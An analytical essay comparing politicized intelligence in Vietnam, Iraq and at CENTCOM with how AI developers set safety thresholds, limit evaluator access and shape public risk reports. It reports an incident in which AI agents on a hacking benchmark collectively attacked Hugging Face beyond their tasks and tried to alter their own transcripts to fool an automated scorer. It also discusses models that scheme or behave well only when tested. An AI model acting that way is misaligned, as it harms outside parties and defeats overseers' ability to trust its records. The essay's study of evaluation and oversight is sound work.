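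Both readings are partly right, because reasonable people could disagree about whether to count the militia as combat troops, and MACV used that disagreement to stay under a ceiling it had already fixed. Abrams's cable is the best evidence that it did, since he argued from what reporters would think and said little about whether the militia fought. Rovner treats the episode as direct pressure from the White House. Ford finds the record less clear about why Carver changed his mind, but concludes that the main reason was a united front of senior officials who feared the political consequences.

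The estimate's wording also helped hide the dispute. In an internal CIA critique, the writer, apparently Adams, conceded that the sentence "our information has substantially improved in the past year" was accurate but argued that it was misleading, because most of the improvement had come in 1965 and 1966, and studies from 1966 had already reached similar or higher numbers. In a later CIA review of a biography of Adams, the reviewer agreed that the estimate had "defined away" the issue. A trial in 1984 and 1985 brought out a huge amount of information about the affair, according to Moïse, a historian of the Tet Offensive. That is one reason the evidence of pressure is much better here than in most cases.

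### Why a threshold invites redefinition

A test score creates no obligation until someone attaches a threshold to it. Suppose a developer has promised stronger security for any model that scores above 50 on some test. Two models that score 49 and 51 may be almost identical, but the second could require months of work and delay the release.

A developer that dislikes the second score can respond in several ways without lying about it. It can change the measure by choosing different tests or deciding which models to include. It can move the threshold. It can also change the burden of proof, so that an uncertain result counts as a pass until somebody shows otherwise. Each of these changes may also be a good idea, which makes them hard to judge from outside.

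### Revisions to safety frameworks

Developers write the thresholds in their own safety frameworks and can revise them. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored 12 companies' frameworks against practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and the median was 18%. Low scores are unsurprising in such a young field. It is more worrying that some companies had weakened commitments without a clear justification, and that thresholds often depended on words like "severe" or "acceptable" with no measurable condition. The reviewers argue that outsiders cannot easily distinguish adaptation from weakening unless companies log their changes and the reasons for them.

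OpenAI gave reasons when it stopped tracking persuasion in April 2025, and Anthropic explained the largest revision of its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the first version committed the company to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level. Version 3.0, from February 2026, separated the plans Anthropic expects to carry out regardless of its competitors from more demanding recommendations for the whole industry, which it will not promise to follow alone.

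Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) presents commitments that depend on what competitors do as a response to a collective action problem. If one careful developer paused while others carried on with weak protections, the least careful would set the pace, and the world might be less safe. Anthropic acknowledges that this has not yet happened but thinks it likely enough to prepare for. The argument is reasonable, but such commitments give the least protection during a race, when companies are most tempted to cut corners. Stelling and colleagues warn that measuring risk relative to competitors could let a whole industry weaken its standards together.

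Earlier versions required specific safeguards at each capability level. Version 3 instead recommends that developers make "a strong argument" that the risks are low. Anthropic concedes that developers may disagree about what good risk assessment looks like. The new approach nominally puts the burden of proof on developers, but they also decide whether their own arguments are strong enough, except where an outside reviewer has a role in that decision.

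Anthropic issued four more versions by 8 July. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz expects any leading developer to modify a threshold, or find another way to ignore it, if a model technically crosses it but seems harmless. Mowshowitz also expects developers to act if a model is obviously risky but technically below the threshold, so the prediction is not simply that companies will cheat. Still, a commitment gives outsiders little reassurance if the company follows it only when it agrees with the result.

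### Anthropic's twofold threshold

One of Anthropic's thresholds concerns AI that speeds up AI research, which could cause other dangerous capabilities to arrive very quickly. Under the July 2026 policy, Anthropic reaches this threshold if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if there is "dramatic acceleration", meaning that Anthropic observes or expects AI capabilities to improve at twice the baseline rate. Acceleration counts only if automated research, as opposed to extra staff or computing power, plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend seems likely to lead to even faster progress.

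The baseline is the faster of two rates: the one Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI, and the fastest it has sustained without such help over at least three generations of models. "Twice" means as much progress in one year as the baseline would give in two. If baseline progress multiplies a model's effective computing power by g each year, then progress s times as fast multiplies it by g^s. In Anthropic's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple, so g is 9, and doubling the rate gives 9², or 81.

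This is a much higher bar than doubling researchers' productivity. Anthropic had reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculated from this figure that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' output. This is Kwa's personal opinion, and some colleagues dispute it. If Kwa is right, Anthropic had already passed a threshold of doubled productivity.

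Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that progress speeds up less than researchers do because research needs computing power for experiments as well as labor. If the two are equally important and only labor speeds up, the pace of discovery rises with the square root of labor, so researchers have to become four times as productive to make discoveries twice as fast. Anthropic's definition suits its purpose better, because the danger comes from how fast capabilities grow. But anyone who hears of a "twofold speed-up in AI research" needs to know whether researchers' productivity or the pace of discovery doubled.

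Estimating the rate requires further choices. Anthropic uses its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, and Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, relay these figures from METR's November assessment and its review of Anthropic's August risk report:

| Basis of the estimate | Speed-up |
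|---|---|
| METR's main analysis of the index | 1.9 |
| The same index under other analytical assumptions | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| With other companies' models included | 1.4 |
| A leading indicator in Anthropic's private August report | 1.97 |
| Judgment of most of METR's team, October 2026 | about 2 |

The choice of which models to include can affect the conclusion. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that anyone looking only at released models could argue that there had been one jump and no lasting change of pace. Adding recent internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9 and made that argument much harder to defend. The starting period also matters, because Anthropic progressed relatively slowly before late 2025, which may exaggerate the later increase.

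METR's main estimate had a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, which includes 2, so whether a company acts at a threshold of 2 could depend entirely on the burden of proof. A company that acts only when it is confident that the rate exceeds 2 would do nothing on this evidence, while one that acts unless it is confident that the rate is below 2 would have to act. A rate of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised METR's team. They judged that AI accounted for roughly 80% of the acceleration by October, though other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025.

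### How Anthropic reported a result just below two

In its public August report, Anthropic said AI had sped up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR also read a private version and calculated from its numbers that Anthropic's central estimate was 1.97. Anthropic said this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added, "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

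The difference between 1.97 and 2 is trivial compared with the uncertainty. With Anthropic's example baseline of 9, effective computing power would multiply by 76 in a year at 1.97 and by 81 at 2. The public wording was accurate about the central estimate, much as the 1967 sentence about improved information was accurate. But readers could learn from it only which side of the threshold Anthropic thought it was on, not how close the threshold was or that the company might already have crossed it.

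In its review, METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the models of 15 July were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that most of the relevant researchers at both organizations leaned toward thinking they had not. So Anthropic's conclusion may well have been right, and METR's main complaint is about how Anthropic presented it. Outsiders can't settle whether the models crossed the threshold, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

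METR had found problems with the February report too. Anthropic had counted one missing survey response as a negative answer, and its argument left out the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before fully automating it. METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but partly because of evidence from outside the report. Both the miscount and the August wording made the situation look more reassuring, although two examples are too few to show a pattern.

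Anthropic's later statements went the other way. In a share prospectus amended on 2 November, it wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold and admitted that it had previously noticed a significant acceleration only afterward. Four days later Cotra, who works at METR but had not worked on the assessment, argued from the public evidence that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. On 9 November, Anthropic wrote in the documentation for its new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, that it did not consider that model to have met the threshold, though it was uncertain. The next day it amended the prospectus again to state that it had met the threshold, based on expected future models and its overall rate of progress. The two statements are compatible because the policy allows Anthropic to count what it expects as well as what it observes.

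A company determined to stay below its own threshold would not have made that announcement. However, investors can sue over risks that a prospectus fails to disclose, so Anthropic had a reason to be more candid there than in a risk report. Meeting the threshold had also become less burdensome. It now requires ambitious security research, comprehensive logging of AI development, alignment assessments and externally reviewed reports, but no unilateral pause. Companies will more readily admit to crossing a line if the admission doesn't stop their work, which is a serious argument for softer commitments. But the admission then changes less. Zinner points out that Anthropic did not say which future models it meant, how much acceleration it expected, or when, so readers could not check the forecast.

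### When a new definition is a correction

Developers sometimes have to revise thresholds because their tests become too easy. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), an independent commentary, observes that Anthropic's best task-based tests of research ability had saturated by August 2026, meaning that models scored too well for the results to distinguish between them. A developer that kept using those tests would meet its commitment but learn very little from the results. Anthropic writes that it cannot yet specify in advance which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold.

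Refusing to revise can be just as convenient. In Vietnam, the CIA wanted to update the count, while MACV defended a number for the irregulars from 1962. MACV agreed to change the categories only when a better estimate of the militia would have raised the total. A rule against changing definitions would have kept the old guess in place.

A changed threshold is more likely to be a genuine correction if the company changed it before knowing the result, when it had less chance to choose the answer. The reasons for the change should also concern the thing being measured, as the CIA's argument about the total insurgency did and Abrams's argument about the press did not. Publishing the result under both the old and the new definition lets readers see how much of the change came from the definition. The company should also publish a rough range for whatever the new definition leaves out, even if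 the evidence is poor. The 1967 estimate left out the militia and gave no number for it.

Anthropic has been open about its policy changes, but the timing of one raises a concern. The company keeps a dated list of policy versions, and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) has a section on its updated threshold for automated AI research. But it made that update between its February and August reports, while its own research was speeding up. Faster progress is also a good reason to define acceleration more carefully, so the timing does not show that the company changed the threshold for its own convenience. Still, it makes a comparison under the old wording more useful. For results close to a threshold, developers could also publish the estimate and its range, not just whether they had crossed the threshold.

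### Verdict on the AI case

A developer's treatment of a threshold has shaped what the public learned from an evaluation (**documented**). In August 2026, Anthropic publicly reported a speed-up below two but privately acknowledged that it might exceed two. METR had seen both versions when it criticized the public wording. The claim that developers redefine thresholds to escape results they already know about is only **plausible**. Developers write the definitions and can benefit from changing them, but no public case shows a revision turning a crossed threshold into an uncrossed one.

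## Access, time and resources

Even with a fair question and a sensible threshold, evaluators need evidence, and the developer owns nearly all of it. The developer decides which version of a model evaluators test, how deeply they may examine it, how long they have, how much computing power they can use and which employees they may talk to. Each limit makes some findings impossible.

Intelligence history is a weak guide to evaluators' access, because an AI developer can withhold all the documents an evaluator could use to check its claims. Intelligence analysts judging a war often depended on the military command for data, but in Vietnam Samuel Adams could still check the command's count of enemy forces against captured documents.

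### From informal pilots to embedded teams

METR tested GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude in early 2023, when it was still part of the Alignment Research Center. It could not fine-tune GPT-4, or train it further to bring out particular abilities. It also never had access to the version OpenAI released, which could handle longer texts and solved some problems better. OpenAI acknowledged that a reliable judgment would require both fine-tuning and access to the released version. In 2024 METR wrote that people should not think of it as having "audited" either model. It had worked under nondisclosure agreements, with no right to tell outsiders what it found, and there was no formal expectation that the results would affect the release.

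Such tests later became routine. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 evaluation reports from March 2023 to September 2026. Developers took part in 12 of them. The other three covered only DeepSeek and Qwen models, which anyone can download, so METR didn't need the developers' help.

Most outside tests still run through an API, an interface that lets evaluators send a model prompts and read its answers. In June 2026, METR (2026) used one to test Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 hard software tasks before release. The model solved some that no public model had solved in METR's tests. METR could not establish an upper limit on the model's abilities, partly because it lacked enough harder tasks. It concluded that the model probably could not fully automate research projects lasting several weeks, but said a more confident answer would need more time, more tests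 and more information from the developer.

By then, evaluators were getting deeper access elsewhere. For the *Frontier Risk Report*, METR could read internal models' raw chains of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks at Anthropic attacking part of the system that monitors the company's AI agents, and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. GovAI counts this as the first embedded assessment at a leading developer.

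The agreements of late 2026 go further, to varying degrees. At Anthropic, METR's team has company laptops, office space and internal tools roughly equivalent to those of the company's own risk assessors, according to Dmytro Syzov's report for the Ukrainian site InternetUA (2026). Anthropic encourages employees to share information with the team as they would with colleagues working on the same risks, and its chief executive has committed to an ongoing arrangement.

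OpenAI tailors access to each assessment. Under the terms Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI offers Apollo Research selected released and unreleased models, versions saved during training, relevant training data, and records of how OpenAI intervened in that training, along with computing resources and contact with researchers who can explain the material. The models open to Transluce include at least one internal-only model, and Transluce's staff will also see raw reasoning, many transcripts and OpenAI's safety case documents. Transluce says this is not comparable to "employee-level" access. Mowshowitz still welcomes the pilots because nobody was forcing OpenAI to do anything.

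### Which version evaluators test

A test of an early version cannot establish what the released model can do, as METR's work on GPT-4 showed. Tests of the final version also become outdated. The UK's AI Security Institute suggests testing again after significant changes, such as connecting a model to web search or letting it handle longer texts.

Some models never undergo a release test. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running on ExploitGym, a hacking benchmark, found a way to exchange messages. About 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the model mainly responsible was an internal research prototype not intended for release. Evaluators who test only models meant for public release cannot find out whether a company's internal use of AI is safe.

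Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) argues that evaluators who test only the finished model could miss scheming in it. A scheming model, it reasons, escapes detection only if it meets two conditions. It must be good at choosing when to misbehave, so that it does nothing flagrant while its developers are watching effectively. Its reasoning must also be too obscure for researchers to work out how it would have acted in other situations. A model partway through training may not yet meet both conditions, so evaluators might catch scheming then that could be hidden by the end of training.

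A developer's own fixes might help to hide a model's alarming reasoning. For example, engineers who notice such reasoning during training might respond by adding examples of more acceptable reasoning. Doing this once may be sensible, but after many rounds it becomes hard to distinguish from training the model to hide its reasoning. Testing the final version cannot reveal how often this happened, so Apollo wants developers to record each intervention and what prompted it, and to share the record with outside reviewers.

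Apollo thinks scheming would likely be much easier to detect during training, but it is very uncertain about this and concedes that no schemer has yet emerged in the wild. It also has an interest in the answer, because it intends to carry out these assessments. But examining earlier versions of a model is worthwhile even if the danger is only plausible. OpenAI has accepted part of the case for doing so by giving Apollo and METR versions saved during training.

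### How deeply they may examine it

Apollo Research (2026) warns that models increasingly recognize when someone is testing them and may behave more safely as a result. An evaluator who sees only a model's answers cannot tell a safe model from one that is behaving well because it has noticed the test. Apollo therefore wants access to models' internal workings, and Tlaie and Farrell (2025) also argue that outside evaluations need to go beyond inputs and outputs. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, includes the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, along with Apollo and METR, among the bodies that lack the time and access for rigorous tests.

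The Hugging Face incident shows how deeper access can let outsiders learn things they could not learn from seeing only the attack. OpenAI invited two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, to investigate how the agents had behaved. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) draws on about 1,300 transcripts with raw reasoning. The investigators could tell from these that agents knew the attack was outside their assigned tasks and joined anyway, partly out of a general inclination to help their "peers".

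However, the investigators could not run the model mainly responsible. Transcripts record what agents did, but finding out whether they would have done something worse in other circumstances takes experiments. That question was also outside the agreed scope. OpenAI said its own researchers could not use the model either, so the restriction probably was not aimed at outsiders, but it limited the findings as much as if it had been.

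Evaluators with deep access may still not get a clear answer. METR found that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted from its November assessment had several plausible interpretations.

### Six days at OpenAI

OpenAI and the investigators planned two days on site. OpenAI then invited them back twice, for two days each time, to answer questions about how it had assembled the data and to provide a more complete set. The investigators at first thought "PHASEONE", a term that kept appearing in the agents' messages, referred to a stage of a project. They learned only on the third visit that it was the name of an agent, usually one that had organized much of the others' work.

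Six days was still a short time to investigate an incident in which some 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. The investigators had to hand much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. They could not repeat some of their earlier experiments on the full data, and they ran out of time to look for the exact plan behind one of the methods that agents in the incident used to fake records.

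OpenAI also set the dates the investigation covered, 26 June to 13 July. It had a reasonable basis for the end date, since the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face took place that day. But some agents had been trying to alter past transcripts of their actions, because they believed an automated scorer would read them. METR saw no sign that they had succeeded by 13 July. According to OpenAI, agents broke into more of the company's systems after that date, and METR cannot rule out that they altered transcripts then.

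METR estimates that the investigation used about $400,000 of computing, all covered by free credits from OpenAI. That is about $67,000 a day for a team of three, excluding salaries. A thorough investigation of the kind METR had proposed earlier would also examine whether the incident was part of a pattern, how the behavior arose in training, and whether the agents would have caused more serious harm in other circumstances. At the same daily rate, a month of such work would use about $2 million of computing. This projection is crude because the team was rushing through an enormous volume of text, and a longer investigation might cost less per day.

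Small budgets make rare behavior especially hard to find. Suppose a model misbehaves in one run out of every 1,000, and the runs are independent. The chance that n runs will all look clean is 0.999ⁿ:

| Runs | Chance of seeing no misbehavior |
|---|---|
| 38 | 96% |
| 1,000 | 37% |
| 3,000 | 5% |

An evaluator who could do only 38 runs would almost certainly see no misbehavior. But OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents for its hacking benchmark, and at the same rate, dozens or more would misbehave.

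### Who pays for the computing

METR takes no payment for its evaluations, but it accepts free access and credits from developers. In the Transluce pilot, OpenAI will pay for the computing and supply the devices and workspace. Evaluators also depend on developers for rate limits, which cap how much an evaluator can run in a given period. OpenAI raised METR's limits for the second and third visits, which METR found very helpful for getting through the data.

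*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek et al., 2026) distinguishes between authority over an evaluation's design and over the resources needed to run it. It counts a charity's grant as the evaluator's own resource, but treats a provider's credits as only partly under the evaluator's control, because the provider can withdraw them. In the 12 African AI evaluation projects studied, evaluators who controlled the design but not the resources never had more than partial independence. For example, Kenyan researchers wrote new tasks for an international test of AI agents in 2025, but the published record does not show them running any models.

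METR's work at OpenAI was very different from those projects, but the same distinction applies. METR could decide how to analyze the transcripts, while OpenAI controlled the credits and the rate limits. An evaluator in this position cannot count on repeating or following up a result once the credits run out. Still, few nonprofits could spend $400,000 in six days, so refusing credits might have meant a much weaker investigation. A separate worry is that evaluators will soften their findings to keep such support.

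### Which employees may talk

Documents describe how a company's safeguards are supposed to work, but employees often know where practice differs. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that conversations with staff help evaluators find their blind spots. Evaluators who cannot talk to staff may never learn that there was other information to request.

At OpenAI, Apollo may talk freely only to employees the company has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches the team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive. None of the four outside groups can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, and Von Arx said only two seemed to be allowed to talk to employees at all. OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations, and that it expects to deepen the relationships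 over time.

Apollo also cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. This rule has some merit, because an employee's casual remark may be wrong. The rule about approved employees is more worrying, because a person with an awkward concern might well stay silent if the company would hear about the conversation first.

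EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that OpenAI narrowed the pilot, which may have left Apollo unable to tell whether the company's models can act against users or whether its safeguards would detect it. The pilot's main conclusions could therefore be in doubt.

### Which limits the developers' reasons justify

Security is a good reason for some limits on access, since attackers target evaluators too. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole one of its access keys for public models in March and probed its systems in May. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive, but it treated both incidents as near misses. Under METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026), only researchers directly involved learn about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a code name. A developer can reasonably vet evaluators and require them to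 work on its premises and machines. Embedding evaluators in this way makes it easier to grant deep access safely, because less of the evidence has to leave the developer's site.

Protecting trade secrets justifies withholding less from evaluators than developers might like. Some material, such as training data, is valuable mainly in bulk, and Apollo points out that a developer can protect it by keeping the analysis on its own computers and restricting how much data leaves. Other secrets, such as an algorithmic improvement, can be explained in a sentence or two, and an evaluator cannot unlearn them. Developers therefore have good reason to withhold design details that an assessment does not need, but less reason to refuse access to all training records, because evaluators could start with an older run or a short stretch of a recent one.

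Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, note that evaluators also need to keep some test questions private so that the tests remain valid. Keeping questions private is harder when evaluators work on a developer's machines, so a developer that insists on this arrangement should agree not to look at them.

Customers' privacy is a sound reason to withhold or anonymize their conversations. It applies much less to records of a company's own agents doing internal work, the subject of most of the 2026 assessments. GovAI observes that developers may also fear that evaluators will uncover improprieties and expose them to legal trouble. That fear is understandable, but it is a poor reason to restrict access, since evaluators are there partly to uncover such problems.

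Assessments take up employees' time. OpenAI's staff were still investigating the Hugging Face incident themselves when they answered METR's questions. This burden can justify limiting the number of interviews, but not letting the company choose the interviewees. Developers can also reduce the burden by using standard contracts and appointing a coordinator. Testing a final version may delay its release, which gives a company a commercial reason to keep the tests short. However, outsiders can examine a training run while it is in progress.

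GovAI proposes a useful standard in which evaluators should have the same access as employees who do comparable work, plus anything else they request unless the developer gives a specific reason to refuse. OpenAI's refusal to let METR run the prototype is consistent with the first part of this standard if OpenAI's own researchers could not run it either. The rule about approved employees and the complete exclusion from Slack probably violate it. Slack contains private and irrelevant messages, so a developer could reasonably give evaluators access only to the channels relevant to the assessment.

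### Verdict on the AI case

Limits on access have restricted what evaluators could conclude (**documented**). METR has said it lacked the access to evaluate GPT-4 properly, and the dates OpenAI set prevented it from determining whether agents later succeeded in altering their records. It is only **plausible** that a developer has restricted access to prevent a finding it feared. Developers have the means and a motive, but no public case shows one doing so, and outsiders would struggle to tell such a refusal from one based on a genuine concern about secrecy.

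## Review, redaction and the public version

Before evaluators' findings are published, managers or developers read the draft and ask for changes, and somebody decides which parts outsiders may see. These steps can make a finding much weaker, even if every reviewer's objections are reasonable and nobody changes the conclusion.

### How uneven review tilts the record

Most drafts improve when colleagues challenge them, but review becomes a problem when unwelcome conclusions attract more challenges than welcome ones. Managers may approve a paper after one reading if they like its conclusion, but ask for more sources, a second opinion and a rewrite if they don't. They can defend each request as a demand for rigor, which is partly why the argument over Robert Gates's editing at the CIA was so hard to settle.

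Suppose analysts write 100 sound drafts with welcome conclusions and 100 with unwelcome ones. Each round of review stops 15% of the sound drafts that reach it, because reviewers make mistakes and authors lose patience. Welcome drafts go through one round and unwelcome drafts through three. The number that survive is

100 × 0.85 = 85 welcome, and 100 × 0.85³ ≈ 61 unwelcome.

About 58% of the finished papers are therefore welcome, although the drafts were evenly split. This share depends only on how many more rounds unwelcome drafts face than welcome ones. With k extra rounds, it is 1 ÷ (1 + 0.85^k), which is 58% for two extra rounds and 69% for five.

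In this example, each round of review treats every draft the same way. Someone who sat in on one round would see ordinary editing, and would have to count the rounds each draft went through to notice the skew.

Uneven review also makes the welcome papers less reliable. Suppose that 20 in every 100 drafts are unsound, and that each round catches half of the unsound drafts that reach it. Then 68 sound and 10 unsound welcome drafts get through, so 13% of the finished welcome papers are unsound, compared with only 5% of the unwelcome ones. Readers should trust the unwelcome papers more, but they can't know this unless somebody tells them about the extra rounds.

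An AI developer could bias its own results if its staff rerun and debug every alarming test but accept reassuring ones without checking. This uneven checking would miss reassuring errors like the miscounted survey response in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, although one error does not show that Anthropic checks alarming results more carefully than reassuring ones.

### The complaints at Central Command

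In summer 2015, civilian analysts from the Defense Intelligence Agency accused officials at US Central Command (CENTCOM), the headquarters running the air campaign against Islamic State, of "improperly reworking" their conclusions to suggest progress. Press accounts later that year described managers sending pessimistic drafts back for more work or not passing them on to their superiors.

Rovner wrote *Is Someone Politicizing Intelligence on ISIS?* when few details of the accusation were public. He saw a resemblance to the dispute over enemy numbers in Vietnam but doubted that the White House was involved. President Barack Obama's commitment to the war was hedged, and no American had died from enemy fire since the air campaign began, so the administration had little need for intelligence to help it win a political fight at home.

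Rovner also thought that the bias could run in either direction. The command might have been overstating its progress, or the analysts might have been exaggerating their pessimism to argue for a bigger war effort. Perhaps nobody was politicizing anything, since an officer who counted dead fighters could honestly report success while an analyst who looked for recaptured territory and political progress honestly reported failure.

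A task force of House Republicans sided with the analysts in August 2016. It reported that the assessments CENTCOM's senior leaders approved had been more positive than events justified, and more positive than other agencies' work. It cited a 2015 survey in which 40% of the command's analysts who responded said somebody had tried to distort or suppress intelligence in the past year. That share is high, even though analysts with a grievance may have been more likely to respond.

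The Defense Department's inspector general published a more cautious verdict in early 2017. The investigators did not substantiate the most serious allegation, that CENTCOM's intelligence leaders had falsified intelligence, and did not conclude that the leaders had deliberately distorted or suppressed it to make the campaign look more successful. But they found that analysts widely believed this was happening, and they criticized the leaders for poor management and communication.

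The case is therefore weak evidence that review skewed the findings. It does show how hard uneven review is to investigate, because investigators of falsification look for an intent to mislead, and reviewers can treat drafts unevenly without one. The analysts' belief could also do damage even if it was wrong, since people who expect gloomy drafts to be sent back three times may stop writing them.

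### The Iraq estimate and its public version

A finished assessment can change again when somebody prepares a version for the public. On 1 October 2002 the US intelligence agencies completed the classified estimate on Iraqi weapons that members of Congress had requested. Three days later the CIA released an unclassified white paper on the same subject. The Senate Intelligence Committee compared the two in its 2004 report on prewar intelligence, and several of the differences concerned the agencies' doubts:

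| Subject | Classified estimate | Public white paper |
|---|---|---|
| Banned weapons programs | "We judge" that Iraq has continued them | Iraq has continued them |
| Chemical weapons | Probably at least 100 metric tons and possibly 500, but "little specific information" | Probably a few hundred metric tons |
| Nuclear program | The State Department's intelligence bureau sees no compelling case for a comprehensive effort | "All intelligence experts agree that Iraq is seeking nuclear weapons" |
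| Aluminum tubes | The State Department's bureau and the Energy Department doubt that Iraq wants them for enriching uranium | "Some" specialists doubt it |
| Drones | Air Force intelligence thinks they are mainly for reconnaissance | No mention of a disagreement |
| Terrorist attacks on the US | Iraq seems to be holding back for now | No mention |

The subtlest change concerned the tubes. The white paper said that specialists disagreed, but it did not name the dissenting departments. One of them, the Energy Department, employed the government's leading experts on centrifuges, the machines for which Iraq supposedly wanted the tubes. Readers who knew this would have taken the disagreement much more seriously.

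Agencies have to leave some things out of a public paper to protect their sources, but the white paper could have kept the words "we judge" and the admission of how little the agencies knew about the chemical stockpile without endangering any source. The Senate committee concluded that removing the caveats misrepresented the agencies' judgments to the public.

National Security Council officials had requested the white paper months earlier, and the agencies had begun drafting it before the estimate existed, so it was not simply a summary of the estimate. Pillar, who oversaw the drafting, later said that the paper's purpose was to strengthen the public case for war and that he regretted his part in it.

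Members of Congress could read the classified version before they voted on 10 and 11 October. At a senator's request, the CIA declassified the judgment about terrorist attacks a few days before the vote. Warner points out that opponents of a policy can also select from intelligence, and he thinks some of the controversy over this estimate fits that pattern. Restoring every caveat would have shown the public how uncertain the agencies were, but the estimate would still have been wrong because most agencies had misjudged Iraq's weapons.

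### Britain's September dossier

The British government had published its own dossier on Iraqi weapons on 24 September 2002. The Joint Intelligence Committee, which writes Britain's most senior intelligence assessments, took responsibility for the text, and its chairman, John Scarlett, worked on it with the prime minister's staff. In March 2002, the committee had privately called its intelligence on the subject "sporadic and patchy". But Tony Blair wrote in the dossier's foreword that the intelligence had established "beyond doubt" that Iraq was still producing chemical and biological weapons.

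The dossier's most famous claim was that Iraq could have some of these weapons ready within 45 minutes of an order. The intelligence behind it apparently referred to short-range battlefield munitions, but the dossier did not say so, and some newspapers took the claim as a threat to British bases in Cyprus. Lord Butler's official review in 2004 concluded that the dossier should not have included the claim without saying what it was believed to refer to. The review also found that the dossier's judgments went to, but not beyond, the outer limits of the available intelligence, and that readers may have thought the evidence was firmer than it was.

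A consumer of the intelligence prompted one late edit. A draft stated that Saddam Hussein was prepared to use chemical and biological weapons if he believed his regime was under threat. Jonathan Powell, Blair's chief of staff, emailed Scarlett that this was a problem because it supported the argument that Iraq would be dangerous only if somebody attacked it. Scarlett removed the condition. He later told Lord Hutton's inquiry that he had gone back to the intelligence and decided that it did not justify the condition. That may be true, but he rechecked the sentence because it was inconvenient, and sentences that helped the government's case did not prompt the same check.

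According to Warner's summary, the British scholars Anthony Glees and Philip Davies saw a conflict of interest between assembling secret intelligence and explaining policy to the public. The same committee did both in the dossier. The committee's reputation for caution made the document persuasive, but few readers could tell which sentences it would have written if nobody had needed to make a public case.

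### Choosing from raw reports

Officials can also bypass the finished assessment and quote the underlying raw reports. These are individual accounts, such as an informant's story, that analysts have not yet weighed against other evidence. An agency that collects thousands of them will always have some that are wrong.

Suppose a government and a terrorist group are not allied, but 30 of an agency's 1,000 reports on contacts between them wrongly suggest that they are. Someone who wants to argue that they are allied can fill a briefing with those 30 reports, all of them genuine documents. Analysts who read the whole file would also see the 970 reports that don't suggest an alliance.

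The best-known accusation of this kind concerns the Pentagon's Office of Special Plans, which Douglas Feith's policy staff set up in 2002 to prepare for war with Iraq. Critics accused it of picking out raw reports that linked Iraq to al-Qaeda and passing them to senior officials, bypassing the intelligence agencies. The Pentagon's inspector general found in 2007 that people were using the office's name for all of Feith's intelligence work, and that other staff under Feith, not the office itself, had carried out the activities he reviewed.

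Those staff briefed Donald Rumsfeld, the defense secretary, in August 2002, and then the CIA director and White House officials. They presented it as known that an Iraqi intelligence officer had met Mohamed Atta, the leader of the September 2001 hijackers, in Prague. The CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency doubted that the meeting had taken place. The staff left out the slide criticizing the agencies' methods when they briefed the CIA director, who would have been best placed to answer that criticism.

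Feith rightly argued that policymakers are entitled to question their intelligence. Analysts had made assumptions about Iraq that deserved a challenge. The inspector general agreed that the work was legal and authorized, but called it inappropriate because the briefings did not clearly show where they departed from the agencies' consensus, so listeners could not tell the agencies' assessment from a challenge to it.

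### Selective scores on an AI leaderboard

Researchers have measured a similar kind of selection in AI, though in rankings of ability rather than safety tests. Chatbot Arena is a website where people compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one, and developers advertise a high place in its rankings. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found that the site let a few large developers test many private versions of a model and publish only the score they preferred. They counted 27 private versions that Meta tested before releasing Llama 4.

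Choosing the best of many scores raises the result even if the versions are equally good, because every score contains some luck. If the luck follows a normal distribution, the best of 27 equally good versions will score about two standard deviations above their true level on average. With a standard deviation of 10 points, Meta would gain about 20 points without improving anything. In the study, identical copies of a model received different scores, which confirmed that luck affects the results.

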